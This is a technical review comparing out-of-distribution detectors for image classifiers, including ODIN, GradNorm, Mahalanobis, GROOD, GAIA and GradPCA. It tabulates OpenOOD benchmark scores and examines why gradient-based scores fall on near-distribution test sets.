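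The ODIN paper includes near-distribution tests, which already show many of the problems found later. Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 at random into 80 classes for training and 20 as unknowns. With a DenseNet, ODIN raised AUROC over MSP from 76.6% to 77.8% on the 20 unknown classes, but from 76.8% to 91.7% on shrunk Tiny ImageNet images. The best settings for the 20 classes were T = 1 and ε = 0.0002, which make ODIN nearly identical to MSP. Liang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an apple, from a training class, and a red pepper, from an unknown class, for which the network's outputs were almost the same.

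ODIN's AUROC gains were also small when one CIFAR dataset was used for training and the other was out-of-distribution. AUROC rose from 89.0% to 89.8% with CIFAR-10 as the training set and from 76.1% to 76.7% with CIFAR-100. ODIN reduced FPR@95 from 57.1% to 47.2% in the CIFAR-10 case, but only from 81.8% to 81.4% in the CIFAR-100 case.

Hsu and colleagues separated new classes from new styles more directly, using DomainNet, which shows the same 345 kinds of object in photographs, sketches and other styles. They trained on photographs of 173 classes and tested semantic shift alone with photographs of the other 172. They divided the classes by index number, so the new classes were not selected to resemble the training ones. Even so, MSP, the plain softmax confidence, had the best AUROC at 75.1%, followed by ODIN at 69.9%, DeConf-C at 69.8% and MDS at 53.6%, the last three with the input step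 chosen on ID data. When the test images were sketches of the training classes, ODIN rose to 80.7% and DeConf-C to 84.5%, while MSP barely changed, at 75.5%.

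## How far do these detectors fall on near-distribution tests?

On DomainNet's new classes, MSP did better than ODIN, MDS and Generalized ODIN. OpenOOD v1.5 shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Zhang and colleagues used ResNet-18s for the CIFAR and ImageNet-200 benchmarks, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. ODIN, GradNorm and MDS scored below MSP on the near sets of all four benchmarks. But on the far sets of ImageNet-1K, ODIN beat MSP by 4.2 points and GradNorm beat it by 5.0.

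Each cell of the table below gives the average AUROC, in per cent, on the near sets and then on the far sets. TempScale is MSP with one temperature for all images, chosen so that the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. MDSEns is the version of the Mahalanobis detector that combines several layers. The last three detectors, ASH, KNN and ViM, are included for comparison because they neither take a gradient nor alter the image. ASH sets most of the activations in a late layer to zero before computing the logits. KNN measures the distance from an image's features to their nearest neighbours among the training images. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside the directions in which training features vary most.

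| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| TempScale | 88.09 / 90.97 | 80.90 / 78.74 | 83.69 / 90.82 | 77.14 / 87.56 |
| MLS | 87.52 / 91.10 | 81.05 / 79.67 | 82.90 / 91.11 | 76.46 / 89.57 |
| ODIN | 82.87 / 87.96 | 79.90 / 79.28 | 80.27 / 91.71 | 74.75 / 89.47 |
| GradNorm | 54.90 / 57.55 | 70.13 / 69.14 | 72.75 / 84.26 | 72.96 / 90.25 |
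| MDS | 84.20 / 89.72 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| MDSEns | 60.43 / 73.90 | 46.31 / 66.00 | 54.32 / 69.27 | 49.67 / 67.52 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 78.20 / 80.58 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| KNN | 90.64 / 92.96 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 74.98 / 81.70 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |

Three of the CIFAR-100 values (near for KNN and ASH, far for MLS) come from *WeiPer* (2024), a paper on another post-hoc detector that lists results for OpenOOD's CIFAR networks.

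ImageNet-1K is the only benchmark where GradNorm beats MSP on the far sets but loses to it on the near ones. On ImageNet-200, GradNorm trails MSP by 5.9 points on the far sets as well, even though the two benchmarks use the same OOD datasets. The difference is the classifier, which has 18 layers and 200 classes for ImageNet-200 and 50 layers and 1,000 classes for ImageNet-1K. GradNorm's success on far sets therefore depends heavily on the network. ODIN beats MSP on the far sets of every benchmark except CIFAR-10.

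### Level, drop and lead over MSP

A detector's fall on near-distribution tests can be measured by its AUROC on those tests, the gap between its far and near AUROC, or how it compares with MSP on the same images. On ImageNet-1K, these measures lead to quite different conclusions.

| Detector (ImageNet-1K) | Near AUROC | Drop from far to near | Lead over MSP, far | Lead over MSP, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
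| MSP | 76.02 | 9.21 | – | – |
| TempScale | 77.14 | 10.42 | +2.33 | +1.12 |
| MLS | 76.46 | 13.11 | +4.34 | +0.44 |
| ODIN | 74.75 | 14.72 | +4.24 | −1.27 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 17.29 | +5.02 | −3.06 |
| MDS | 55.44 | 18.81 | −10.98 | −20.58 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 17.57 | +10.51 | +2.15 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 19.08 | +4.95 | −4.92 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 20.60 | +7.45 | −3.94 |

ASH drops slightly more than GradNorm but has the highest near score in the table, because it starts from a much higher far score. A higher far score makes the drop larger, and this accounts for most of the extra drop in GradNorm and ODIN compared with MSP. GradNorm drops 8.1 points more than MSP, 5.0 because its far score is higher and 3.1 because its near score is lower. ODIN drops 5.5 points more than MSP, 4.2 of them because its far score is higher.

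Conversely, a detector with a small drop can still be useless. On CIFAR-10, GradNorm and MSP both drop by 2.7 points, but GradNorm starts at 57.55%, not far above chance.

ViM and KNN don't use gradients, but on ImageNet-1K they fall further than GradNorm and score lower on the near sets. Detectors that don't use gradients can therefore also drop sharply and score below MSP on near sets. Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet sets by difficulty, so comparing a detector's near score with MSP's is more informative here than comparing it with the detector's own far score.

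Zhang and colleagues found that, across detectors, near scores rise with far scores, but more slowly. Replacing MSP with ASH reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs of ID and OOD images from 14.8% to 4.3% on the far sets, but only from 24.0% to 21.8% on the near sets. They suggest that this may be partly because near-OOD images are difficult and partly because earlier researchers mainly designed and evaluated their methods on far sets.

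Some of these gaps are more certain than others. On ImageNet-200, ODIN trails MSP by 3.1 points on the near sets, and the standard deviation over three training runs is below 0.1 for both. On CIFAR-10, ODIN trails by 5.2 points with a standard deviation of 1.85. MDS trails MSP there by 3.8 points with a standard deviation of 2.40, so the size of that gap is quite uncertain. The 1.3-point gap between ODIN and MSP on ImageNet-1K comes from a single network, and another training run could well change it.

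### The CIFAR results set by set

*WeiPer* also lists the scores for each CIFAR test set. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 comes from the same source as the training images, while Tiny ImageNet comes from a different one. ODIN trails MSP by 5.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.3 on Tiny ImageNet, GradNorm by 32.8 and 33.5, and MDS by 3.6 and 4.1. Each detector's gap is nearly as large on CIFAR-100 as on Tiny ImageNet, so a change of image source cannot account for most of it.

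The detectors differ more in FPR@95 than in AUROC. Under OpenOOD's convention, FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. On the near sets for CIFAR-10, it is 48.2% for MSP, 61.3% for MLS, 76.2% for ODIN and 94.7% for GradNorm. MLS is much worse than MSP by this measure, although their AUROCs differ by only half a point.

GradNorm also fails on every far set for CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 63.7% on MNIST, 60.5% on Places365, 53.9% on SVHN and 52.1% on Textures. The product formula suggests a reason. If a ten-class network gives its top class probability p and every other class less than 0.1, the output factor is 2(p − 0.1). A familiar image with p = 0.999 gets 1.798 and an unfamiliar one with p = 0.95 gets 1.70. MSP ranks the two correctly, but GradNorm reverses the order if the unfamiliar image's feature norm is 6% larger. CIFAR-10 classifiers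 are right about 95% of the time and usually very confident, so differences in the output factor will often be this small. The ranking then depends mostly on the feature norm, which does not seem to carry much useful information in these networks.

In its original paper, GradNorm scored 85.2% on Places365 with a small ResNet, about 25 points higher than on OpenOOD's ResNet-18. The choice of network could explain much of the difference, since GradNorm also did worse on wider networks in the original paper. GradNorm barely detects anything on OpenOOD's ResNet-18, so its CIFAR-10 scores there are poor evidence about near-OOD detection.

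MDSEns is excellent on one far set and poor on the others. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it reaches 99.2% on MNIST but only 66.6% on SVHN and 52.5% on Places365. With CIFAR-100, it scores 98.2% on MNIST and 42.3% on Places365, which is worse than guessing. Lee and colleagues reported 99.1% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, more than 30 points above OpenOOD's figure, but they fitted the layer weights to SVHN images. The networks also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, but it is a reason to doubt that the original figure predicts performance on unknown classes.

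### Does the step on the image do harm?

The OpenOOD results include three detectors that resemble ODIN without its perturbation of the input image. MSP corresponds to a temperature of 1, TempScale uses a temperature chosen for calibration, and MLS is close to the high-temperature limit. All three beat ODIN on the near sets of all four benchmarks despite their different temperatures, so the perturbation is the most likely cause of ODIN's lower scores.

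The comparison with MLS gives a rough estimate of how much harm it does.

| ODIN minus MLS, in points of AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near sets | −4.65 | −1.15 | −2.63 | −1.71 |
| Far sets | −3.14 | −0.39 | +0.60 | −0.10 |

The step doesn't do much for the far sets either. On the far sets of ImageNet-1K, ODIN beats MSP by 4.2 points, while MLS, which needs only a forward pass, beats MSP by 4.3. Most of the gradient's apparent benefit there could therefore come from using logits instead of probabilities.

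A score can get worse in this way even though the step raises the confidence of every image. Let g be the top logit minus the mean logit. At high temperature, ODIN after a small step of size ε ranks images approximately by

g(x) + ε · ‖∇_x g(x)‖₁.

The added term helps if familiar images have larger gradients than unfamiliar ones. Suppose instead that a cat image has g = 9 and a gradient norm of 500, while a porcupine image has g = 8 and a gradient norm of 1,500. With ε = 0.0014, the cat's score rises to 9.7 and the porcupine's to 10.1, so the step reverses a correct ranking. Raising the temperature further would not prevent this, since it shrinks g and its gradient by the same factor.

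The far sets for CIFAR show that gradient size depends on more than whether an object is familiar. MNIST and SVHN both consist of digits, which no CIFAR class includes. On MNIST, ODIN scores above MLS by 1.1 points for the CIFAR-10 networks and 4.9 points for the CIFAR-100 networks. On SVHN, it scores 7.1 points below MLS for both groups of networks. Since both datasets show digits, the opposite effects must come from how the digits look or how the network processes them.

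The tuning options may also prevent ODIN from avoiding the harm. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl and colleagues, 2026) followed OpenOOD's protocol and searched over temperatures of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and step sizes of 0.0014 and 0.0028, with no option to leave out the step. In Liang and colleagues' original ODIN experiment on 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes, the best step was 0.0002, a seventh of the smaller size. If Zhang and colleagues used the same options, and pixel values had the same scale, their search could not reach the best setting for these near classes.

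OpenOOD tunes on near-OOD images for CIFAR, and the step still seems to hurt detection most on CIFAR-10, so the easy validation images it uses for ImageNet cannot be the whole explanation.

A cleaner test would run ODIN on the same networks with ε = 0. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which proposes a score called LogitGap. In its full form, LogitGap is the average difference between the top logit and each of the others, and it ranks images exactly as ODIN does at high temperature without the perturbation step. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, they report 88.0% for LogitGap against CIFAR-100 and 89.7% against Tiny ImageNet, compared with 82.2% and 83.6% for ODIN. However, their experiments use only some of the logits, by default the largest fifth, which for ten classes would leave only the gap between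 the top two. They also describe the network as a ResNet-50, while their baseline figures match OpenOOD's for ResNet-18. The results point in the same direction as the comparison with MLS, but they don't establish how much the perturbation step lowers ODIN's performance.

For the Mahalanobis detector, the distance itself seems to be the main problem. Krumpl and colleagues list no adjustable setting for MDS, whereas the original method had a step size to choose, so the version in this software probably uses the distance without a step. RMDS, a later variant, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images, which removes the part of the distance that does not help to tell one class from another. This change alone raises the near score from 55.4% to 77.0% on ImageNet-1K and from 58.7% to 80.2% on CIFAR-100, bringing the detector from far below MSP to about the same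 level.

### Generalized ODIN

Generalized ODIN uses a special last layer, so its scores reflect a different network as well as a different detector. On CIFAR-10 it scores 89.1% on the near sets and 95.5% on the far sets, which is 1.1 and 4.8 points above MSP. It loses its advantage on the near sets on larger problems. On ImageNet-200 it scores 77.3% on the near sets, 6.1 points below MSP, and 92.3% on the far sets, 2.2 points above it. On ImageNet-1K it scores 70.8% on the near sets, 5.3 points below MSP, and 85.5% on the far sets, about level with it.

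It also classifies the familiar images slightly less accurately than the ordinary network, with 84.6% accuracy compared with 86.4% on ImageNet-200, and 74.9% compared with 76.2% on ImageNet-1K. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues used official checkpoints of the training-based methods where possible and otherwise fine-tuned an existing ResNet-50 for 30 epochs. Training the new layer and the rest of the network together from the start might give a better result, so the ImageNet-1K score is weaker evidence against the method than the ImageNet-200 score, for which each network had a full training run.

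### SSB-hard and NINCO separately

OpenOOD's near score for ImageNet averages SSB-hard and NINCO, so a detector that trails MSP on this average could still match it on one of the two datasets. Bitterwolf and colleagues did not test any gradient-based or input-altering detectors in their NINCO evaluation, so the evidence has to come from later comparisons.

| Network trained on ImageNet-1K | Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO |
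|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | MSP | 67.38 | 77.50 |
| MobileNetV3-L | MSP | 70.61 | 78.81 |
| ConvNeXt-B | MSP | 75.46 | 81.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | MSP | 68.94 | 78.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | ASH | 53.90 | 52.51 |
| ViT-B/16 | GradNorm | 42.96 | 35.60 |

The scores for the first three networks, all convolutional, come from *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), and those for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, come from *WeiPer*. On every network, MSP does better on NINCO than on SSB-hard, by 5.6 to 10.1 points. SSB-hard contains some images of ImageNet-1K classes, which may account for part of the difference.

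On ViT-B/16, GradNorm ranks unfamiliar images as more familiar than images from the training classes, and it does even worse on NINCO than on SSB-hard. The output factor alone should not cause this, because MSP also gives confident predictions higher scores and stays well above chance on the same network. The feature norm is the more likely cause, since multiplying by it would reverse the ranking if unfamiliar images tend to produce larger features in this transformer.

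ASH also drops almost to chance on ViT-B/16, although it has the best near score in the table for OpenOOD's ResNet-50. GradNorm's result is therefore partly an example of a wider problem, that detectors designed around the features of convolutional networks fail on transformers. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they compared ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, another transformer. ASH and ReAct, which caps large activations, did much worse on the transformers than on the ResNet, while RMDS did much better.

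*Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) compares detectors on SSB-hard using a convolutional network trained on only 100 ImageNet classes. It reports an AUROC of 80.9% for both MSP and TempScale, 79.6% for MLS, 77.4% for Generalized ODIN, 76.1% for ODIN, 70.5% for GradNorm and 60.2% for MDS. RMDS scores highest among the post-hoc detectors, at 83.7%. ODIN trails MSP by 4.8 points and GradNorm trails it by 10.4, even though SSB-hard comes from the same database as the training images. ODIN is also 3.5 points below MLS, which fits the suspicion that its image perturbation does harm.

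These deficits are larger than those on OpenOOD's near sets for ImageNet-1K, where ODIN trails MSP by 1.3 points and GradNorm trails it by 3.1. The number of training classes may matter, since GradNorm's near deficit with 200 classes (ImageNet-200) is 10.6 points, much closer to the figure for 100 classes. But the networks also differ, and the OpenOOD averages include NINCO, so the effect of the number of classes can't be isolated from these results.

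### The effect of the network and its training

The choice of network can change near-distribution scores more than the choice among the better detectors. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compares 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks. The best detector's AUROC on SSB-hard ranges from 78.3% on one network to 92.7% on EVA02-L, a large vision transformer. ViM is the best detector on EVA02-L, but it does worse than MSP on the near-distribution sets with OpenOOD's ResNet-50.

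The high scores in this comparison overstate how well the detectors would do in practice, for two reasons. The best detector is chosen after the test results are known, and large networks are often trained on image collections much broader than ImageNet-1K. For instance, pre-training on the full ImageNet database includes images of the classes that SSB-hard treats as unknown. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this overlap by using only networks trained on ImageNet-1K.

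Zhang and colleagues found no such gain from architecture alone. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T were not noticeably better than the ResNet-50 at OOD detection, although they classify about 81% of the ImageNet-1K test images correctly, compared with its 76%. Pre-training helped more. On both near and far sets, a simple classifier on top of the features of DINOv2, a network trained on a large image collection without labels, did better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same backbone. The comparison used only MSP and MLS, so it is unclear whether gradient-based scores would also improve.

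Data augmentation (altering the training images to make them more varied) can also improve near scores. With AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, the near AUROC on ImageNet-1K rises from 76.0% to 77.5% for MSP and from 78.2% to 82.2% for ASH. But the same change in training can help one detector and hurt another. On ImageNet-200, RegMixup raises MSP's near score by 0.8 points and lowers ASH's by 3.0.

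Krumpl and colleagues studied the effect of training more systematically, testing 21 detectors, including ODIN and GradNorm, on 56 ResNet-50s trained with different recipes. They used eight datasets in four groups: near, far, "extreme" (MNIST and the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST) and synthetic. Across all eight datasets, a network's accuracy had almost no correlation with its OOD detection performance (rank correlation 0.04).

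Some training recipes improve accuracy but worsen detection. The standard ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.2% and an average AUROC of 89.1% over all detectors and datasets. A newer recipe from torchvision, a software library that supplies pre-trained networks, raises accuracy to 80.9% but lowers the average AUROC to 74.3%. This recipe includes MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. OpenOOD's sample code loads the older torchvision weights, so testing the same detectors on the newer weights could give very different results.

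Even on far sets, a detector's success may depend on the training recipe. For iNaturalist, Krumpl and colleagues report that the FPR@95 of the maximum logit rises from 30.6% with the standard network to 57.7% with MixUp, 70.9% with CutMix and 77.5% with the newer torchvision recipe. The torchvision recipe also reduces the mean length of the feature vectors to about a third of the standard network's. The standard deviation of the lengths falls by only about a quarter, so they vary roughly twice as much relative to the mean. Because GradNorm multiplies by a feature norm, this variation could add a good deal of noise to its score, whereas shrinking all the vectors equally would not change its ranking.

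Krumpl and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the experiment contributes to the variation in AUROC. The group of OOD datasets accounts for 34%, the network for 10% and the detector for 7%. The pairing of detector and network accounts for another 21%, and the pairing of detector and dataset group for 5%. When they left out the near sets, the dataset group's share fell to about 7%, so most of the difference in difficulty between groups comes from the near sets being hard for nearly every combination of detector and network. These shares depend on which networks and detectors were studied, and many of the 56 networks were trained in unusual ways, such as on adversarial examples. Within this collection, though, a detector's relative performance depends more on the network it is paired with than on whether the test images are near or far.

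## Do later gradient-based detectors close the gap?

Later detectors use gradients differently from ODIN and GradNorm. One of them, GROOD, scores above MSP on the near sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, but not on those for CIFAR-100. *GROOD* (ElAraby, Sahoo and colleagues, 2023) reports near-OOD figures for this detector and for GAIA, another gradient-based detector, on OpenOOD's four standard benchmarks. The main ImageNet comparisons for two other later detectors, GradOrth and GradPCA, cover only far sets. Most of the newer methods also use statistics of the training images, so gradients may not be the reason for any improvement in near scores.

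### GradNorm without the gradient

GradNorm's score is the feature norm multiplied by the prediction's distance from uniform, so one can replace that distance with another measure of confidence. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) tried several measures in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*. For ImageNet-1K, they used the same type of network and the same four far sets as Huang and colleagues. The table gives the average AUROC, in per cent, for each measure, both alone and multiplied by the L1 norm of the features.

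| Measure of confidence | Alone | Times the feature norm |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Distance from uniform | 81.6 | 86.4 (GradNorm) |
| Energy score | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| Sum of squared probabilities | 79.9 | 74.8 |

Multiplying the energy score by the feature norm beats GradNorm on all four sets without using a gradient. Igoe and colleagues conclude that GradNorm works because it combines the features with the output. They also reached 91.7% by changing the norm's exponent to 0.3, but they acknowledge that they chose that value using the test sets.

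They proposed a gradient score of their own, ExGrad. GradNorm averages the gradients for all labels equally and then measures the size of the average. ExGrad measures the size of each label's gradient first, then averages the sizes using the network's predicted probabilities as weights. For the last layer, this gives

ExGrad(x) = 2 · (Σ_k |φ_k|) × Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j).

With a feature norm of 100, a prediction of (0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02) scores 37 and a less certain one of (0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05) scores 93. Because uncertainty raises the score, a high score should indicate an unfamiliar image. But familiar images tend to have larger feature norms, which also raise the score.

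ExGrad averages 92.5% on six pairings of MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm. On ImageNet-1K it reaches only 69.4%, about ten points below MSP. The conflict between its two factors can't fully explain this result. The sum of squared probabilities rises as ExGrad's output factor falls, so it should agree with the feature norm, yet multiplying it by the norm still lowers its AUROC. Igoe and colleagues suspect that the large number of classes plays a part, but they have no firm explanation.

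The gradient for the last layer reduces to quantities from the forward pass. Gradients for earlier layers have no such simple form, so they are more likely to contain extra information, but the results so far are not encouraging. On ImageNet-1K, Huang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 86.3% for GradNorm with the last layer, 81.1% with all the weights and 76.4% with only the first block of layers. In Igoe and colleagues' experiments on the small datasets, using all the weights lowered GradNorm's score from 90.6% to 89.2% and left ExGrad's almost unchanged.

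Igoe and colleagues' comparisons include no near-distribution datasets, so they don't show which combination of features and output would do best on SSB-hard or NINCO. But the algebra holds for any image, so GradNorm's low scores on near-distribution datasets are evidence about the feature norm and the predicted probabilities. They don't show whether gradients from earlier layers would help.

### GAIA and GROOD on the OpenOOD benchmarks

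*GAIA* (2023) builds on attribution, which uses gradients to estimate how much each part of an image or of a network's internal features contributes to the prediction. GAIA differentiates the class outputs with respect to the feature maps (the grids of activations inside a convolutional network) and measures how abnormal the resulting gradients are. The GAIA-Z version bases this measure on a shortage of zeros among the gradients, while GAIA-A summarises the gradients channel by channel.

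GROOD starts from the mean feature vector of each training class, as MDS does. It adds one artificial point q, the OOD prototype, as a reference for unfamiliar images. A softmax over the negative distances from the image's features h to all these points gives a probability for each class and a probability p_ood for the prototype. GROOD then takes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to q, which is

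∇_q = p_ood(h) · (h − q)/‖h − q‖₂.

This vector has length p_ood and points from the prototype towards the image's features. The score is the distance from this vector to the nearest training image's vector, so a high score means the image is unfamiliar.

For example, suppose a training image lies 4 units from its class mean and 6 units from the prototype, and every other class mean is too far away to matter. Its p_ood is 1/(1 + e²), or 0.12. A test image 5 units from both has a p_ood of 0.50. The distance between the two vectors is 0.38 if they point the same way and 0.51 if they are perpendicular. A porcupine image whose features fall close to the *cat* mean would have a low p_ood, and GROOD would probably accept it.

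ElAraby and colleagues build the prototype without OOD images. They take a training image's activations after the first block of the network and mix them with the mean activations of the second most likely class. They pass the mixture through the remaining layers, and the prototype is the mean of the resulting feature vectors. They fix the mixing weight at one half and use a single nearest neighbour, which worked best in a test on CIFAR-10.

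The next table gives AUROC on the near sets, then the far sets, using the same datasets and network types as OpenOOD's results. The last column shows the best post-hoc detector that doesn't use gradients in ElAraby and colleagues' comparison, chosen separately for each AUROC value. GEN measures a form of entropy of the predicted probabilities, fDBD uses the distance from the features to class boundaries, and NCI uses the tendency of trained features to cluster by class.

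| Training data | MSP | GAIA | GROOD | Best without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 85.1 / 92.1 | 91.16 / 93.8 | 90.64 (KNN) / 93.48 (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 70.75 / 86.2 | 78.9 / 84.44 | 81.31 (GEN) / 82.40 (KNN) |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 75.1 / 88.14 | 83.4 / 92.19 | 84.2 (fDBD) / 93.90 (ASH) |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02 / 85.23 | 66.98 / 90.2 | 78.91 / 94.8 | 78.6 (NCI) / 95.5 (NCI) |

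ElAraby and colleagues list ASH at 95.1% on the far sets of ImageNet-1K. OpenOOD's own figure of 95.74% would put it just above NCI.

On the near sets, GROOD beats MSP by 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet-1K. It matches MSP on ImageNet-200 and falls 1.4 points below it on CIFAR-100. Compared with the best gradient-free detector, GROOD leads by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on ImageNet-1K, and trails on ImageNet-200 and CIFAR-100. The ImageNet-1K lead was measured on a single network, so it could easily disappear with another training run. GROOD has therefore caught up with the better gradient-free detectors on some near sets, but its far score on ImageNet-1K is still 15.9 points above its near score.

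GAIA does much better on far sets than on near ones. On CIFAR-100 it has the highest far score in the table, but its near score is 9.5 points below MSP's. On ImageNet-1K it beats MSP by 5.0 points on the far sets and trails it by 9.0 on the near sets. GAIA's results vary widely between networks trained by the same recipe, with a standard deviation on the near sets of 10.2 points for CIFAR-10 and 9.8 for ImageNet-200. Its near-set deficits on those two benchmarks are therefore uncertain, but its deficit on CIFAR-100 is clear because the standard deviation there is 2.1.

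GROOD is more robust than GradNorm to a change of architecture. On ViT-B/16, it scores 76.5% on the near sets for ImageNet-1K, compared with 74.1% for KNN and 39.3% for GradNorm. ElAraby and colleagues don't list MSP for this network, but the MSP scores in *WeiPer* for SSB-hard and NINCO average 73.5%. The two papers report identical GradNorm figures, which suggests that they used the same weights, so GROOD's lead over MSP is about three points.

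### Where GROOD's near scores come from

GROOD's gradient depends only on the image's features, the class means and the prototype, so computing it requires no backpropagation through the network. The gradient can't add information that the features lack, but it can still help by rearranging the features so that distances between them are more useful.

ElAraby and colleagues tested the parts of the method on CIFAR-10. Distance to the prototype alone gives a near-distribution AUROC of 79.9%, while the full method gives 91.2%. They take this as evidence that gradients carry more information than distances. But the full method also uses the class means and a search through the training images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gradient's effect.

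On the near sets for CIFAR-10, the L1 norm of GROOD's gradient, without the nearest-neighbour search, scores 89.4%, 1.3 points above MSP. KNN, which searches the training features without computing a gradient, scores 90.6%. A nearest-neighbour search alone therefore gives most of GROOD's advantage on CIFAR-10. That isn't true on ImageNet-1K, where KNN scores 71.1% and GROOD 78.9%. Something in GROOD's use of class means and a prototype seems to help there, but ElAraby and colleagues tested the gradient norm without the search only on CIFAR-10.

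They did vary the prototype on all four benchmarks. The table gives near AUROC only.

| Source of the prototype | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed training features (standard) | 91.16 | 78.9 | 83.4 | 78.91 |
| Corrupted CIFAR images | 90.55 | 80.27 | 83.9 | 83.5 |
| OpenOOD's validation images | 91.01 | 80.92 | 81.86 | 78.05 |
| Uniform noise | 90.9 | 77.26 | 82.84 | 75.23 |
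| Mean of the class means | 88.5 | 77.2 | 82.3 | 71.25 |
| 100 images from the OOD test set | 95.4 | 85.5 | 92.1 | 91.0 |

On ImageNet-1K, the choice of prototype changes the near score by more than 12 points, even among prototypes that don't use test images. This difference is about four times GROOD's lead over MSP, although the gradient formula is the same in every row. The best prototype there, 100 corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures, is an odd choice for a network trained on ImageNet, and it makes little difference on the other benchmarks. Choosing it for its score would amount to tuning on the test sets.

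The last row comes from an idealised experiment in which ElAraby and colleagues built a separate prototype for each OOD test set from 100 of its images, then tested on the rest. Near AUROC on ImageNet-1K rose to 91.0%, so the features of a standard ResNet-50 contain information that separates most of these images from the training classes. However, the prototype may have picked up anything the test images have in common, including their source. When they used images from the other OOD datasets instead, near AUROC was only 79%, about the same as with the synthetic prototype. The improvement depended on having examples from that test set, which a detector would not normally have.

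The best prototype also depends on how the network was trained. For a CIFAR-100 network trained on mixtures of internal features, ElAraby and colleagues replaced their mixed prototype with the mean of the class means, because the network's training had already included mixtures. With this prototype, their detector scored 81.1% on the near sets, compared with 78.0% for KNN and 50.0% for GradNorm. The same prototype scored 77.2% on their ordinary CIFAR-100 networks.

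### GradOrth and GradPCA

GradOrth and GradPCA compare the direction of an image's gradient with directions typical of the training data. GradOrth finds the main directions in the last-layer activations of training images and projects the test image's loss gradient onto them. On ImageNet-1K, *GradOrth* (2023) reports an average AUROC of 96.3% with a ResNet, compared with 87.3% for GradNorm and 82.0% for MSP. These averages cover four OOD sets (iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures), none of which is near-OOD for ImageNet.

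GradPCA, which Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GradPCA*, works with the gradients themselves. In well-trained classifiers, images of the same class tend to produce similar weight gradients, so the gradients of familiar images lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. GradPCA computes the mean gradient of each training class and finds the main directions among these means. It then subtracts the overall mean from the test image's gradient to get g, and scores the image by the share of g's length that lies within the subspace:

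s(x) = ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖,

where P is the projection onto the subspace. If the subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates, g = (3, 4, 1) scores 5/5.1, or 0.98, and g = (3, 4, 12) scores 5/13, or 0.38. Multiplying g by ten changes neither score, whereas GradNorm measures only the size of its gradient.

Seleznova and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an image must be OOD if the squared share of its gradient's length kept in the projection is below 1 − 2ε/(λ − ε). Here λ measures how much the familiar gradients vary along the weakest direction of their subspace, and ε is the error in estimating that variation. If ε is a tenth of λ, the limit is 0.78. An image above the limit may still be OOD. For example, if a doughnut produced nearly the same gradient as a bagel, that gradient would keep almost all its length in the projection, and the doughnut would be classified as familiar.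 The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the kind of image that makes near-OOD detection hard.

For ImageNet-1K, Seleznova and colleagues used the same kinds of far set as *GradOrth* and compared two ResNets, one pretrained on the much larger ImageNet-21K and one trained only on ImageNet-1K. The figures are average far AUROC. The default GradPCA keeps enough directions to account for 99% of the variation and needs no tuning on OOD images. The detector CoRP applies a non-linear form of principal component analysis to the features, and DICE removes the less important weights before computing the logits.

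| Detector | 101 layers, pre-trained on ImageNet-21K | 50 layers, ImageNet-1K only |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.7 | 71.5 |
| ODIN | 66.3 | 82.6 |
| GAIA-A | 47.4 | 87.9 |
| GAIA-Z | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| GradOrth | 66.1 | 90.3 |
| GradPCA | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| CoRP (no gradient) | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| DICE (no gradient) | 70.6 | 91.7 |

These figures are not comparable with OpenOOD's, partly because the ID images come from ImageNetV2, a different test set for the same classes. In the table, GradPCA is the only gradient-based detector that does well on both networks. From one network to the other, GradOrth drops from 90.3% to 66.1%, and GAIA-A drops from well above MSP to below chance. A high score on far sets with one network is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well with another, and even weaker evidence that it will do well on near sets.

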